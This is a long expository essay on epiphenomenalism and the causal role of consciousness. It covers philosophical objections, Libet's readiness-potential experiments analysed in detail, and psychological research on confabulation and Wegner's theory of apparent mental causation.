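If epiphenomenalism about experience is true, Hilda's pain also does not cause her to say "I am in pain". Events in her brain produce the words, and it seems they would do so even without the pain. Her words then seem to give no one, including her, any evidence about her pain. The same problem applies to epiphenomenalists' own arguments, because their zombie twins, physical duplicates who lack experience, would publish the same arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this objection is the most powerful reason for rejecting the view. If the objection succeeds, then by their own account epiphenomenalists could never know that their view is true.

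A version of this objection changed Jackson's mind. In 1982 he had argued that effects can be evidence for one another. Someone who reads in *The Times* that Spurs won has good reason to think that *The Telegraph* reports it too, although neither paper gets its results from the other. Likewise, he said, we can reason from other people's behaviour back to its causes in their brains, and from there to their qualia. But in a later postscript he pointed out that we trust this kind of inference only because newspaper reports in general have affected us, which is how we learned how they come about. He also came to think that Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes. Seeing red leaves a memory trace in her brain, and a false trace would have given her the same knowledge without her ever seeing red. He held that our opinions should not go further than the best account of their causes requires,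 and the best account of Mary's opinion includes nothing non-physical.

William Robinson denies that a pain must cause the knowledge of it. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that an interactionist is right: a brain event causes the pain, the pain causes a second brain event, and this causes a third, which produces the words "I am in pain". The pain does not directly cause the third brain event, but an interactionist will surely say that this event conveys knowledge of the pain. Nothing in the event itself shows whether it came about through the pain or through the pain's cause. According to Robinson, it conveys knowledge of the pain because it would not be happening unless the pain had recently occurred. This is equally true if the first brain event causes both the pain and the later brain events, so an epiphenomenalist can claim the same knowledge.

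The reply depends on how we understand "would not be happening unless". As with the barometer, Lewis would hold the first brain event fixed and imagine the pain failing to follow. The words would then still come out on an epiphenomenalist view, but not on an interactionist one. Robinson therefore has to be making the weaker claim that, as things actually work, the words are a reliable sign of the pain. That may well be enough for knowledge. We can know from a falling barometer that a storm is coming, although the storm cannot have caused the reading because it has not happened yet. But people learned to trust barometers by also watching the weather, and if epiphenomenalism is true, no one's brain has ever registered a pain separately from the brain events that cause it.

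Chalmers answers by separating knowledge of experience from causation. He thinks that we are directly acquainted with our experiences. When Hilda believes that she is in pain, the pain is part of the belief, and having the pain justifies it. Her zombie twin makes the same sounds but lacks both the pain and the justification, so it does not know what Hilda knows. This explains how Hilda could know that she is in pain, but her knowledge is still not why she says so. The physical side of her belief produces her words, just as it does in her twin, even though her words are true and she knows they are.

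### Pauen's objection

In 2006, Michael Pauen raised a further difficulty, which arises even if we know what we are experiencing at each moment. Epiphenomenalists believe that laws link kinds of brain event to kinds of experience. They also think these laws are independent of physics, so a world could have had the same physical laws as ours but none of the linking ones. Pauen asked what evidence they have that we do not live in such a world.

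Evidence for a law has to come from more than one case. Hilda would have to rely on memory to know that the same kind of brain event accompanied pain yesterday and last week. But if her past pains had no effects, they did not help form her memories. Her brain would now contain the same memory traces even if last week's brain events had occurred with a different feeling, or with none.

Alexander Staudacher replied that this is like demanding proof that one is not a brain in a vat. Nobody can prove that, but we still take ourselves to know about tables and chairs, and physicists do not have to answer the sceptic before they start work. Interactionists would also be in trouble if they had to meet such challenges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a similar challenge for physicalists, in which an experience might be identical to a neural property combined with a phase of the Moon,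 while memory depends on the neural property alone. No memory could rule this out, and physicalists do not feel obliged to rule it out.

Staudacher is right that nobody could meet Pauen's standard of proof. However, we ordinarily think that tables help cause our beliefs about tables, and the sceptic has to replace this view with a strange story about brains in vats. On the epiphenomenalist's own theory, by contrast, past pains had no part in causing our memories of them. She can reply that the brain events behind the memories also caused the pains, but that is the law Pauen wanted evidence for. I think this is a serious problem for epiphenomenalism rather than a refutation, since we all at some point use memory to defend our trust in memory.

 

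### Changing the experience alone

Much of the argument so far has left the word "cause" undefined. According to James Woodward's interventionist account, developed in a 2003 book, X causes Y if changing X alone would change Y. Whatever changes X must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and must not be correlated with some other cause of Y. Experimenters already reason this way. Mice with long tails have offspring with long tails, but cutting off the parents' tails without changing their genes does not shorten the offspring's tails. So genes cause both, and the parents' tails do not cause the offspring's.

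In 2007 Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober applied this account to the exclusion argument. Showing that pain does nothing beyond what the brain does would seem to require removing the pain, keeping its neural basis the same, and seeing whether behaviour changed. We can remove a tail without changing the genes, but Shapiro and Sober argued that we cannot remove a mental state without changing the brain state that realises it. If a pain cannot be absent while its neural basis is present, it makes no sense to ask what the pain would do with the basis held fixed. The fact that pain adds nothing to the effect of its basis is therefore not evidence that pain has no effect. We should change the pain along with its basis, as a painkiller does, and if people then stop clutching their jaws, we can say that the pain was a cause.

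Joseph Baltimore, in *Defending the piggyback principle against Shapiro and Sober's empirical approach* (2010), defends the principle that a property with no causal powers beyond those of its physical basis does not cause an effect unless it is identical to that basis. Michael Baumgartner argues in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* that Woodward's account is incompatible with non-reductive physicalism. Any change to the pain also changes its neural basis, which affects behaviour separately, so the painkiller does not count as an intervention on pain by Woodward's original definition. Woodward answered that we should not have to control for a property's own basis, because the rule about controlling for other causes was meant for separate causes that could in principle vary independently.

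Woodward's amendment is reasonable, and we need something like it if we want to say that an earthquake, as well as the movement of the atoms in the ground, knocked down a wall. But it applies only when the basis necessitates the higher-level property. If pain is identical to a brain state, the two cannot be varied separately, and the pain has all the brain state's effects. If pain is distinct from the brain state but necessitated by it, the amended account lets pain be a cause. If only a law of nature connects them, as Jackson in 1982 and Chalmers supposed, the brain state could in principle occur without the pain, even though nobody could bring this about. We can then meaningfully ask what would happen without the pain, and causal closure implies that Hilda would still go to the tap.

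Shapiro and Sober's argument helps physicalists against Kim but does not refute dualist epiphenomenalism. Whether we could change an experience without changing its physical basis depends on whether experience is physical, which was already in dispute.

The causal role of conscious intentions is easier to test. An intention and the person's awareness of it may well depend on different events in the brain. If they do, an experimenter could in principle alter the awareness, leave the intention as it was, and see whether the person's hand still moved. This test would not require separating an experience from its own neural basis.

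### Two proposals from 2025

Two recent papers try to give consciousness a causal role, one by reinterpreting closure and the other by rejecting it.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, argue that closure does not follow from physics. The laws of physics describe how one state of a system leads to the next, but they do not specify causes and effects. We identify those by considering what we could change by changing something else. For example, the equation "force equals mass times acceleration" can be rearranged to solve for any term, but we can change an object's acceleration by changing the force on it and not the other way round. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi therefore accept that physical states alone determine later physical states, but deny that this rules out mental causes.

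They then describe a system with two levels. The lower level consists of the states of neurons and synapses. The higher level consists of whole neural networks, which they treat as mathematical functions, and a changing list that selects and orders some of these functions. The list defines an equation that the selected networks ought to satisfy. For instance, the equation might require two networks to give the same result whichever acts first. The system measures how far the networks are from satisfying the equation and adjusts their neurons to reduce the error. Because changing the list changes the neurons, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that the whole acts on its parts, and they propose this as a model of mental causation.

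Ohmura and Kuniyoshi are right that physics does not contain the word "cause", but the exclusion argument does not need it. If earlier physical states are enough to determine where Hilda's hand goes, we can still ask what her pain adds. In the model, physical states in the brain represent the list and determine how it changes. A thermostat's setting controls a boiler in much the same way, and we can call the setting a cause without supposing that it involves any experience. The proposal is therefore a reasonable account of how a goal or an intention could control lower-level activity, but it does not address epiphenomenalism about experience. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that they are agnostic about phenomenal qualities considered on their own. They assume that consciousness, once generated, affects the list by changing attention, and do not derive this from the model.

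Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, argues that the felt qualities themselves have physical effects. The main argument is that information about qualia gets into the physical world, as when people write about how blue the ocean looks, and it is hard to see how it could if qualia have no effects. Brownstein imagines an island whose inhabitants have been zombies from birth and have never met a conscious being. According to an epiphenomenalist, they might still come to talk about the colours and feelings in their minds. Brownstein thinks this extremely unlikely unless someone had precisely arranged the initial positions of the particles to make it happen.

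Brownstein's alternative relies on quantum mechanics, which generally gives only the probabilities of different outcomes, calculated using the Born rule. Brownstein suggests that qualia influence which outcome occurs, much as railway points determine which track a train takes. Looking back, we would find a physical explanation for each step and would not notice the influence of qualia. Chalmers had earlier considered the related possibility that consciousness makes a quantum system settle into one of its possible states.

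The island argument is the weak step. Brownstein does not calculate how likely the zombies' talk would be, and it might arise in an ordinary way. A brain that keeps track of its own states, but has no access to how its neurons produce them, could well describe them as simple, private and hard to explain. If such self-monitoring is useful, natural selection can produce it without any special arrangement of particles, as it produced eyes. The example assumes that a purely physical brain could not come to talk like this, which is what Brownstein would need to show.

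The quantum proposal faces a separate problem. If outcomes in the brain follow the Born rule exactly, physical conditions fix how often each outcome occurs, and a feeling cannot make any of them more likely. Brownstein accepts this and concludes that the Born rule is not strictly correct. The proposal is therefore testable, unlike most theories about qualia, because quantum events in a conscious brain should depart from the standard probabilities. Physicists have found no such departure in the systems they have measured, but they have not looked for one in a working human brain.

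## The readiness potential and Libet's experiments, 1964 to 1985

To test whether awareness of an intention comes early enough to start a movement, an experimenter has to know when the brain begins preparing the movement. Physiologists had no good way to measure this until 1964, when the neurologist Hans Helmut Kornhuber and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential (RP), or *Bereitschaftspotential*, in people voluntarily moving a finger in their Freiburg experiments.

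### Averaging backwards from the movement

Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of brain cells. The readiness potential is only roughly ten millionths of a volt (10 microvolts), so the brain's other activity usually hides it in the recording of a single movement. Researchers therefore record many movements, line the recordings up at the same event and average them. Unrelated activity is as likely to be positive as negative at any moment, so most of it cancels out, and what remains shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. With 40 trials, unrelated fluctuations of 20 microvolts shrink to about 3, while a shift of 10 microvolts that occurs every time is still 10.

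Researchers were already averaging the brain's responses to clicks and flashes, using each stimulus to trigger the equipment. A spontaneous movement has no stimulus, and by the time the muscle becomes active, the brain activity of interest is over. Kornhuber and Deecke solved this problem by storing their recordings on magnetic tape and playing the tape backwards. Each burst of muscle activity then came first and could trigger the averaging of the brain activity that had preceded it.

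This method examines only brain activity that preceded a movement. If similar slow shifts often occurred while people sat still, the method would miss them. This is one reason researchers after 2010 could propose that much of the RP is random fluctuation.

### Half a second of brain activity

Libet came to the readiness potential from research on touch. During surgery on awake patients, he had applied weak electrical pulses to the part of the cortex that receives signals from the skin, and the patients felt something only if the pulses continued for about half a second. In 1965 he proposed that every conscious experience needs a substantial period of suitable brain activity, and that activity that ends too soon remains unconscious.

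However, people do not seem to feel a touch half a second late. Libet proposed that the brain dates the experience back to roughly when the first signal from the skin arrived. In a 1979 study, he and his colleagues compared a brief pulse on the skin with stimulation of the medial lemniscus, a bundle of fibres that carries touch signals up through the brain. The lemniscus stimulation lasted 200 milliseconds (ms), but when people judged its timing against the skin pulse, they placed it within a few tens of milliseconds of its onset.

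The half-second figure is open to question because applying a weak current to the cortex is an unusual way to excite it, and some of the half-second may be the time the current needs to take effect. But the hypothesis gave Libet a reason to expect a delay in voluntary action too. If awareness of wanting to move also takes time to develop, it should lag behind the brain activity that produces it.

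### The 1983 experiment

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) looked for this delay by measuring the readiness potential and the time of awareness for the same movements. They tested six right-handed college students, but the published results come from five because one student's readiness potentials were too small to be of much use.

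After at least one half-day of training, each student attended six to eight half-day sessions, usually one a week. The student lay back in a lounge chair and looked at the centre of a small round screen about two metres away. A warning tone gave the student one to three seconds to relax and blink. A spot of light then began to circle the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but completed each circle in 2.56 seconds. The student had to wait for one full circle, then flick the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any time after that. In most sessions the researchers also told the students "to let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning when to move.

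Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, which the researchers counted as time zero. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. The researchers averaged the scalp recordings from each series of 40 movements to get one readiness potential (RP).

A few seconds after each movement, the student reported where the spot had been at a certain moment. In a W series, this was when they first became aware of wanting to move. In an M series, it was when they became aware of actually moving. In an S series, the student stayed still while the experimenter delivered a barely noticeable pulse to the back of the hand at an unpredictable time, and the student then reported where the spot had been when they felt it. Since the researchers knew exactly when the pulse had occurred, they could work out how early or late a student's reports tended to be.

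The students made their reports in two ways, which alternated between sessions. In the first, they read the position off the dial, where each of the 60 marked "seconds" lasted about 43 ms. In the second, the spot came to rest somewhere on the dial and the student said whether it had been there before the awareness, after it, or at the same time. One such series, from a student known as S.B., shows how the researchers turned these answers into a time. The resting positions were 15 ms apart and covered the period from 400 ms before the movement to 200 ms after it. S.B. answered "awareness first" for 19 positions, and "together" for 8, which counted half each. (One answer was missing. The researchers gave it half a point, which cancelled a half-point correction in their formula.) The total is 23 points, so they counted back 23 steps from the latest position:

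200 − (23 × 15) = −145

S.B. therefore became aware of wanting to move about 145 ms before the muscle became active. The two ways of reporting gave similar results overall.

### What they found

The times at which the students reported wanting to move averaged 204 ms before the muscle became active, and their reported times for actually moving averaged 86 ms before. Their reported times for feeling the skin pulse averaged 47 ms before the pulse occurred.

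The RPs began earlier than W, but by very different amounts. Libet and colleagues sorted them into three types by their shape and when the main negative shift began. Type I occurred in series where the student remembered planning at least some of the 40 movements, which included sensing that one was coming within the next second or so. Types II and III occurred in series where the student described every movement as spontaneous.

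| Type of RP | Number of series | Average RP onset | Average W time | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (some planning) | 12 | −1025 ms | −233 ms | about 800 ms |
| II (no planning) | 20 | −535 ms | −192 ms | 343 ms |
| III (no planning) | 5 | −270 ms | −183 ms | 87 ms |

S.B.'s first session belongs to type II. The RP began at −550 ms and the average W time was −54 ms, a gap of 496 ms. S.B. also reported the skin pulses 12 ms too early on average. If the W reports were too early by the same amount, the true average W time was −42 ms and the gap was 508 ms.

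The figures usually quoted, with the RP beginning 550 ms before the movement and awareness following 350 ms later, come from the type II series. Using these alone makes the gap look somewhat larger than it was. The type III movements were just as spontaneous, and the researchers classed them separately partly because their RPs started late. Across all 25 unplanned series, the RP preceded awareness by about 290 ms on average.

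### How much the measurements can bear

An RP is an average over 40 movements, so Libet and colleagues could not compare the onset of brain activity with the time of awareness for a single movement. An average begins to rise as soon as some of the trials do. If brain activity began at −600 ms in half of the movements and at −200 ms in the other half, the averaged RP would begin at −600 ms. A W time of −250 ms would then appear to come well after the onset of brain activity, even though awareness came before the brain activity in half of the movements.

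The researchers saw this problem and replied that if a few unusually early trials were responsible, some series would by chance contain hardly any of them, and in those series W would have come before the RP. But the main shift began before the average W time in every series. They added that the type II shift rises too abruptly for a few early trials to have produced it. These are good replies to the suggestion that only a few trials were early, but they are less effective if onsets regularly varied over a wide range, because every series would then contain many early ones.

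Deciding where a slow, bumpy curve starts is partly a matter of judgement. One investigator picked out the onset of the main shift by eye, and a second checked it. The researchers also used a more mechanical measure of onset, the point after which 90 per cent of the area between the curve and its baseline lay. For type II series the two measures agree closely on average (−535 and −527 ms), but individual series can differ a great deal. In S.B.'s first session the mechanical measure puts the onset at −1076 ms instead of −550 ms, which widens the gap from about half a second to more than a second. The equipment stored only the last 1.4 seconds before each movement, so it could not have detected an earlier onset. One type I onset falls at that limit.

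The reports also varied widely between people. The error for the skin pulses averaged 47 ms, but the student G.L. consistently reported feeling the pulse 120 to 217 ms before it happened, whereas B.D. reported it 45 to 135 ms late. These errors are about as large as the interval between wanting to move and moving. Correcting for them usually made the gap between the RP and awareness larger, as it did for S.B., but it made the gap smaller for B.D. In B.D.'s first session, the correction reduces the gap from 175 ms to 40 ms, and if we also use the mechanical measure of onset, awareness comes 65 ms *before* the RP.

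The error in timing a pulse on the hand may not tell us the error in timing an urge, because an urge may grow gradually, without the sharp beginning of a pulse. Libet's own theory of touch also holds that the brain dates a sensation back to the arrival of the signal. If so, a student who reports the pulse at the right time actually experienced it later, and we can't tell from the report how much later. We don't know whether the brain does something similar with the experience of wanting to move.

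Students' M reports placed the movement 86 ms before the muscle was active, and still about 40 ms before it after correction for errors with the skin pulse, so they cannot have been feeling the hand move. Libet and colleagues suggested that the students were instead aware of the brain sending its command to the muscle, and noted that another electrical change, the motor potential, begins about 50 ms before the muscle responds. If they were right, people who sincerely report when they "actually moved" may be timing a different event, and something similar might be true of W. W times were also about 50 ms earlier when the students had done an M series first, although the difference was close to borderline statistical significance. Later researchers tested the reliability of W reports in other ways.

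In three series, students said some of their movements had surprised them because they had not been aware of any urge beforehand. The researchers found this reassuring, since it suggested that students felt free to say when they had noticed nothing. It also suggests that a voluntary movement of this kind can occur without prior awareness of an urge. As with Huxley's frog, this doesn't show that awareness has no effect when it is present.

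None of these problems removes the main result for type II. An error of 50 or even 100 ms would leave most of a 343 ms gap in place. The type III series are much weaker evidence. Only two of the five students produced them, and the average gap of 87 ms is no bigger than the errors these students made with the skin pulse. In one series from the student S.S., W came before the onset of the averaged RP in 17 of the 40 movements. (The mechanical measure puts the start of the type III potentials much earlier, at −517 ms, but then the result depends on which measure we choose.)

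### Libet's conclusion and the debate of 1985

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain usually begins a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously, and they took this as support for Libet's 1965 hypothesis. They thought the conclusion probably extended to other quick, unplanned acts, but not to acts that follow conscious deliberation, which they had not studied.

In *Unconscious cerebral initiative and the role of conscious will in voluntary action* (1985), Libet described two ways in which consciousness might still affect a movement that the brain had begun to prepare. It might allow or veto the movement, or the movement might need a conscious trigger to occur. Either way, awareness of the intention affects what the body does, so Libet did not accept epiphenomenalism about conscious intention. His experiments still became "iconic evidence" for epiphenomenalist interpretations of consciousness,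 according to Closer To Truth's *Libet's Mind Time*.

More than twenty commentaries by psychologists, physiologists and philosophers appeared alongside the 1985 article. Many of the objections concerned the clock. Psychologists had known since the nineteenth century that people make mistakes when judging whether two events are simultaneous, and that they tend to perceive the event they are attending to as earlier. Libet answered with the skin-pulse series, in which students had to divide their attention in the same way and made errors that were mostly too small to matter. That is a reasonable answer for errors in reading the clock, but not for difficulties peculiar to noticing an urge.

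Another worry was that watching for an urge might alter the process under study. The RPs began at similar times whether students were reporting W, M or nothing, so the task probably did not change the RP. It could still have changed the students' awareness, for example by making them notice urges they would normally have overlooked, and comparing RPs would not reveal this.

A person might also become aware of an urge early on but fail to remember its first moments. W would then be the time when the awareness became memorable. In 1983 the researchers had replied that the students needed to remember only the position of the spot, not the urge itself. This doesn't help much, because a student who has forgotten the start of an urge will not know which position to report. Their better reply was that the suggestion was untestable at the time and had no evidence in its favour. They also claimed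 only that the brain starts before any awareness that people can recall.

Eccles, a dualist and Popper's co-author, proposed that the mind times its intentions to coincide with moments when the cortex is more active. Averaging would then produce a slow rise before the movement even if the brain had not started to prepare it. Libet and colleagues had already considered a related non-dualist idea, in which randomly varying brain activity leads to movement when it reaches a threshold. The brain would "decide" only at that point, possibly at about the same time as W. They answered that something must first shift the random activity towards the threshold, and that this shift would begin at the onset of the RP, before awareness. This assumes that random activity cannot reach the threshold on its own. Researchers returned to this question about twenty-five years later.

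Some commentators thought Libet's surprise at his own results revealed a hidden dualism, since, as Nahmias later observed, only a dualist should expect awareness without earlier brain activity. The experiment was still informative, because materialists had no reason to predict a delay of a third of a second. They could have expected awareness to arise as soon as preparation began, or a few milliseconds later.

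Flicking a wrist may also be a poor example of a voluntary act. Libet thought it ideal because the movement has no further meaning and nothing outside the person determines when it happens. But that also left the students with no reason to prefer one moment to another. If conscious thought affects action mainly by weighing reasons, an experiment that gives people no reasons to weigh is likely to miss its effect.

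### Urges and decisions

Most of these objections are about whether the RP begins before awareness. The philosopher Alfred Mele accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that it does, and asks what mental process its onset marks. Wanting to do something is different from deciding to do it. You may have an urge to scream at an irritating colleague and decide not to. If the onset of the RP marks the beginning of an urge, or of some other step towards a decision, the experiment does not show that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.

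A philosopher writing in New Humanist sets out an argument for this reading and attributes it to an invented philosopher called Phil. The argument relies on two further experiments by Libet. In one, people flexed their wrists at a prearranged clock time, and a ramp-like RP appeared beforehand. In the other, Libet told people to prepare to flex at a prearranged time but to stop themselves 100 to 200 ms before it. The ramp looked much the same until about 150 to 250 ms before the set time, when it died away.

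People in the second experiment knew from the start that they were not going to flex. Phil argues that they therefore cannot have decided to flex, just as you cannot decide to hop forwards and backwards at once if you know that this is impossible. So the early part of their ramp did not represent a decision to flex. If the matching part of the ramp in the first experiment represents the same thing, it did not represent a decision either, and the RP in the main experiment may not have done so. Phil suggests that the ramp reflects a growing urge, or the bodily readiness that usually goes with an urge.

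The argument has two weak points. Different brain processes can produce similar curves on the scalp, particularly after averaging, so the ramps may not reflect the same process. The main experiment also differed from the other two, because nobody had arranged a time in advance and the RP began later. The argument therefore doesn't prove that the RP in the main experiment was an urge. But Libet treated it as a decision mainly because it regularly came before the movement, and an urge would do so too.

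The students' own descriptions also support Mele's distinction. The researchers used "urge", "intention", "decision" and "wanting" for the experience to be reported, but the students usually settled on "wanting" or "urge". W may therefore be the time at which they noticed an urge, and the decision to act on it may have come later. In that case, the brain would start to generate an urge about 550 ms before the movement, and the person would become aware of it about 200 ms before the movement and then consciously decide to move. Libet would be right that consciousness did not start this process, but a New Humanist article questions whether anyone ever thought that producing urges was the job of free will. Libet and colleagues came close to allowing for this sequence when they wrote that the brain decides to initiate the act "or, at the least, prepare to initiate" it.

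If the final command leaves the brain about 50 ms before the muscle responds, this sequence gives a person only around 150 ms to notice the urge and decide to act on it. The students may also have made no separate decision. Their distal intention was already to move when an urge came, so they may have had nothing left to decide unless they chose to hold back, as some said they occasionally did. If they made no separate decision, W marks only when they noticed the urge.

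## Awareness as an explanation given after the act, 1977 to 2026

Even if awareness of wanting to move comes too late to start the movement, people feel sure that they started it. Some psychologists think this feeling is part of an explanation that the brain puts together from what the body has just done or is about to do. In Wegner's version, separate systems produce and interpret behaviour.

The brain's explanation could be correct, but the evidence for the theory comes mostly from cases where people give a false explanation of their own behaviour and believe it. Psychologists call this confabulation.

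### Mistaken reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected many such cases. In one study, they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. (The researchers found this effect by accident while trying to vary how the garments smelled.) Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

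In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, made them more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all of them still remembered the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

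Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. Some people had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help, and all of them credited that instead.

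Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by consulting their general beliefs about what causes what. Their best evidence came from 152 students who read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no measurable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who read the description said that it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' reports apparently contained nothing that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

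The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga reached a similar view by studying patients with divided brains. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. If a picture appears briefly to the left of where such a patient is looking, only the right hemisphere receives it. This hemisphere controls the left hand, but in most people it cannot speak.

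In a test from the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient called P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to choose matching pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had information about his choice of the shovel but not about the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up explanations for what the person does, and that everyone has one.

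Gazzaniga saw similar explanations in other patients, but so few people have had this operation that nobody has been able to repeat the test on a large group. The findings also may not apply to people with intact brains. P.S. gave a false explanation because surgeons had cut off the information he needed for a true one, whereas the interpreter in an intact brain receives that information and may usually be right. The case does not show that an unconscious process chose the shovel, because P.S.'s right hemisphere may have been conscious of the snow but unable to report it.

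People with intact brains can also give false explanations of their choices. In 2005 the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with colleagues, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 pairs, he used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter if we include suspicions they mentioned afterwards. Several gave reasons that fitted only the wrong photograph. One man said he had chosen the woman because he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

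Johansson and Hall called this "choice blindness". It has held up well in later experiments, many by the same group. When the group repeated the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket, shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

The man who liked earrings cannot have been remembering his reason, because he was explaining a choice he had not made. But he may have had a conscious reason for his original choice and forgotten it within seconds. A person can also be wrong about why they acted even when a conscious state did cause the act. Suppose a shopper looks at four pairs of stockings, comes to think that the last is the finest, and says so. Its position affected her opinion without her knowing, but her opinion may still have caused her choice. Nisbett and Wilson showed that people misjudge what influences their opinions, not that conscious opinions have no influence on what people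 do.

### How often people are right

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They were no better than their participants at guessing which factors would matter. They also accepted that an item's position might have been only one of several causes, so people who gave other reasons may have been partly right. Some participants, they added, may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. Participants answered seconds or minutes after the event, so the studies could not show what they might have noticed while choosing.

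Much of their review relied on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that is supposed to make people change their attitudes to match what they have done. In a typical experiment, people who freely agree to write an essay against their own views come to agree with it more, but do not report having changed their minds. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat this type of experiment, which did not find the expected effect. If people's attitudes did not change, then those who reported no change were correct. The stocking and word-pair studies do not depend on dissonance, but they were small, and large direct replications of them are hard to find.

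In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how well people know their own reasons for more ordinary choices. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. The homes differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had influenced their choices. The researchers estimated each feature's actual influence from the choices and compared these estimates with the participants' reports.

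People's reports matched the estimates well. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would mean that reports rose and fell exactly with the estimates and 0 would mean no relation. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which made their reports easy to get right, but excluding these people still left averages of 0.75 and 0.82. Participants found it harder to describe their method, such as whether they had ignored everything except the most important feature. Between 35 and 47 per cent described it completely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

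To test whether participants were only guessing as an outsider would, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers still did worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. By contrast, readers of *Rabbit, Run* reported nothing that outsiders had not predicted. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to guess the results for homes. The scientists expected an average correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

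The instructions may have helped, because they told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Knowing how much a kitchen mattered doesn't prove that this knowledge affected the choice. But the study makes it hard to believe that people usually invent their reasons afterwards. It is compatible with the stocking study, because someone comparing homes by size is thinking about size, whereas few people comparing stockings are thinking about where each pair lies on the table. People seem to know quite well which of the things they considered mattered to them, but they seem poor at detecting influences they weren't considering.

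### Wegner's theory of conscious will

Wegner's theory concerns the feeling that you did something, which is different from knowing why you did it. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley ask us to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. It moves, and when we think a little later that it will move again, it does. We would probably begin to feel that we were moving it. They argue that we are in the same position with our own arms and legs, since we have thoughts about what they will do and then see them do it.

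On this theory, a person feels that a thought caused an act when three conditions hold:

- **Priority.** The thought comes shortly before the act. If the branch moved first, you would only be noticing the movement. Wegner and Wheatley guessed that the thought has to come within the last few seconds, or perhaps the last 30.
- **Consistency.** The thought matches the act. If you thought about the branch and a nearby chicken fell over, you would not feel responsible.
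- **Exclusivity.** The thought seems to be the only cause. If you saw a lumberjack shaking the branch, the feeling would disappear.

The brain infers from these cues that the thought caused the act, and the person experiences this inference as willing the act. Nahmias (2005) traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume's account of how people perceive causes in general, which held that we only ever observe one thing regularly following another. An unconscious process in the brain might produce both the thought and the act, just as a common cause produces both the change in the barometer and the storm.

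People can disown their own actions when exclusivity fails. Wegner and Valerie Fuller asked students to answer simple questions, such as whether Washington, DC is the capital of the United States, on behalf of a partner whose fingers rested on theirs. The students were supposed to sense the partner's tiny muscle movements and press "yes" or "no" to match. But the partner was working with the researchers and could not hear the questions. The students answered 87 per cent correctly, so the answers must have come from them, but they attributed 37 per cent of the influence to the partner.

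Wegner and Wheatley's own experiment, "I Spy", tested the opposite error, in which people feel that they intended something another person did. A student and a supposed fellow participant, who was again working with the researchers, put their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small toys. They stopped roughly every 30 seconds, and the student rated each stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

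The student also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials, the partner had secret instructions to move the cursor to a particular toy, such as a swan, and stop there. The student heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. As the priority condition predicts, students gave higher ratings of intention when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it earlier or afterward.

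The result rests on fairly little data. Fifty-one students took part, but the partner often failed to force the stop, which left only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each interval. Eight students had usable ratings for all four intervals. A result like this would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. In a later experiment by Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner, people tried to stop a moving square that the computer could also have stopped. They felt more responsible when they had seen the stopping position just beforehand. This supports the general idea, but the experiment did not repeat "I Spy".

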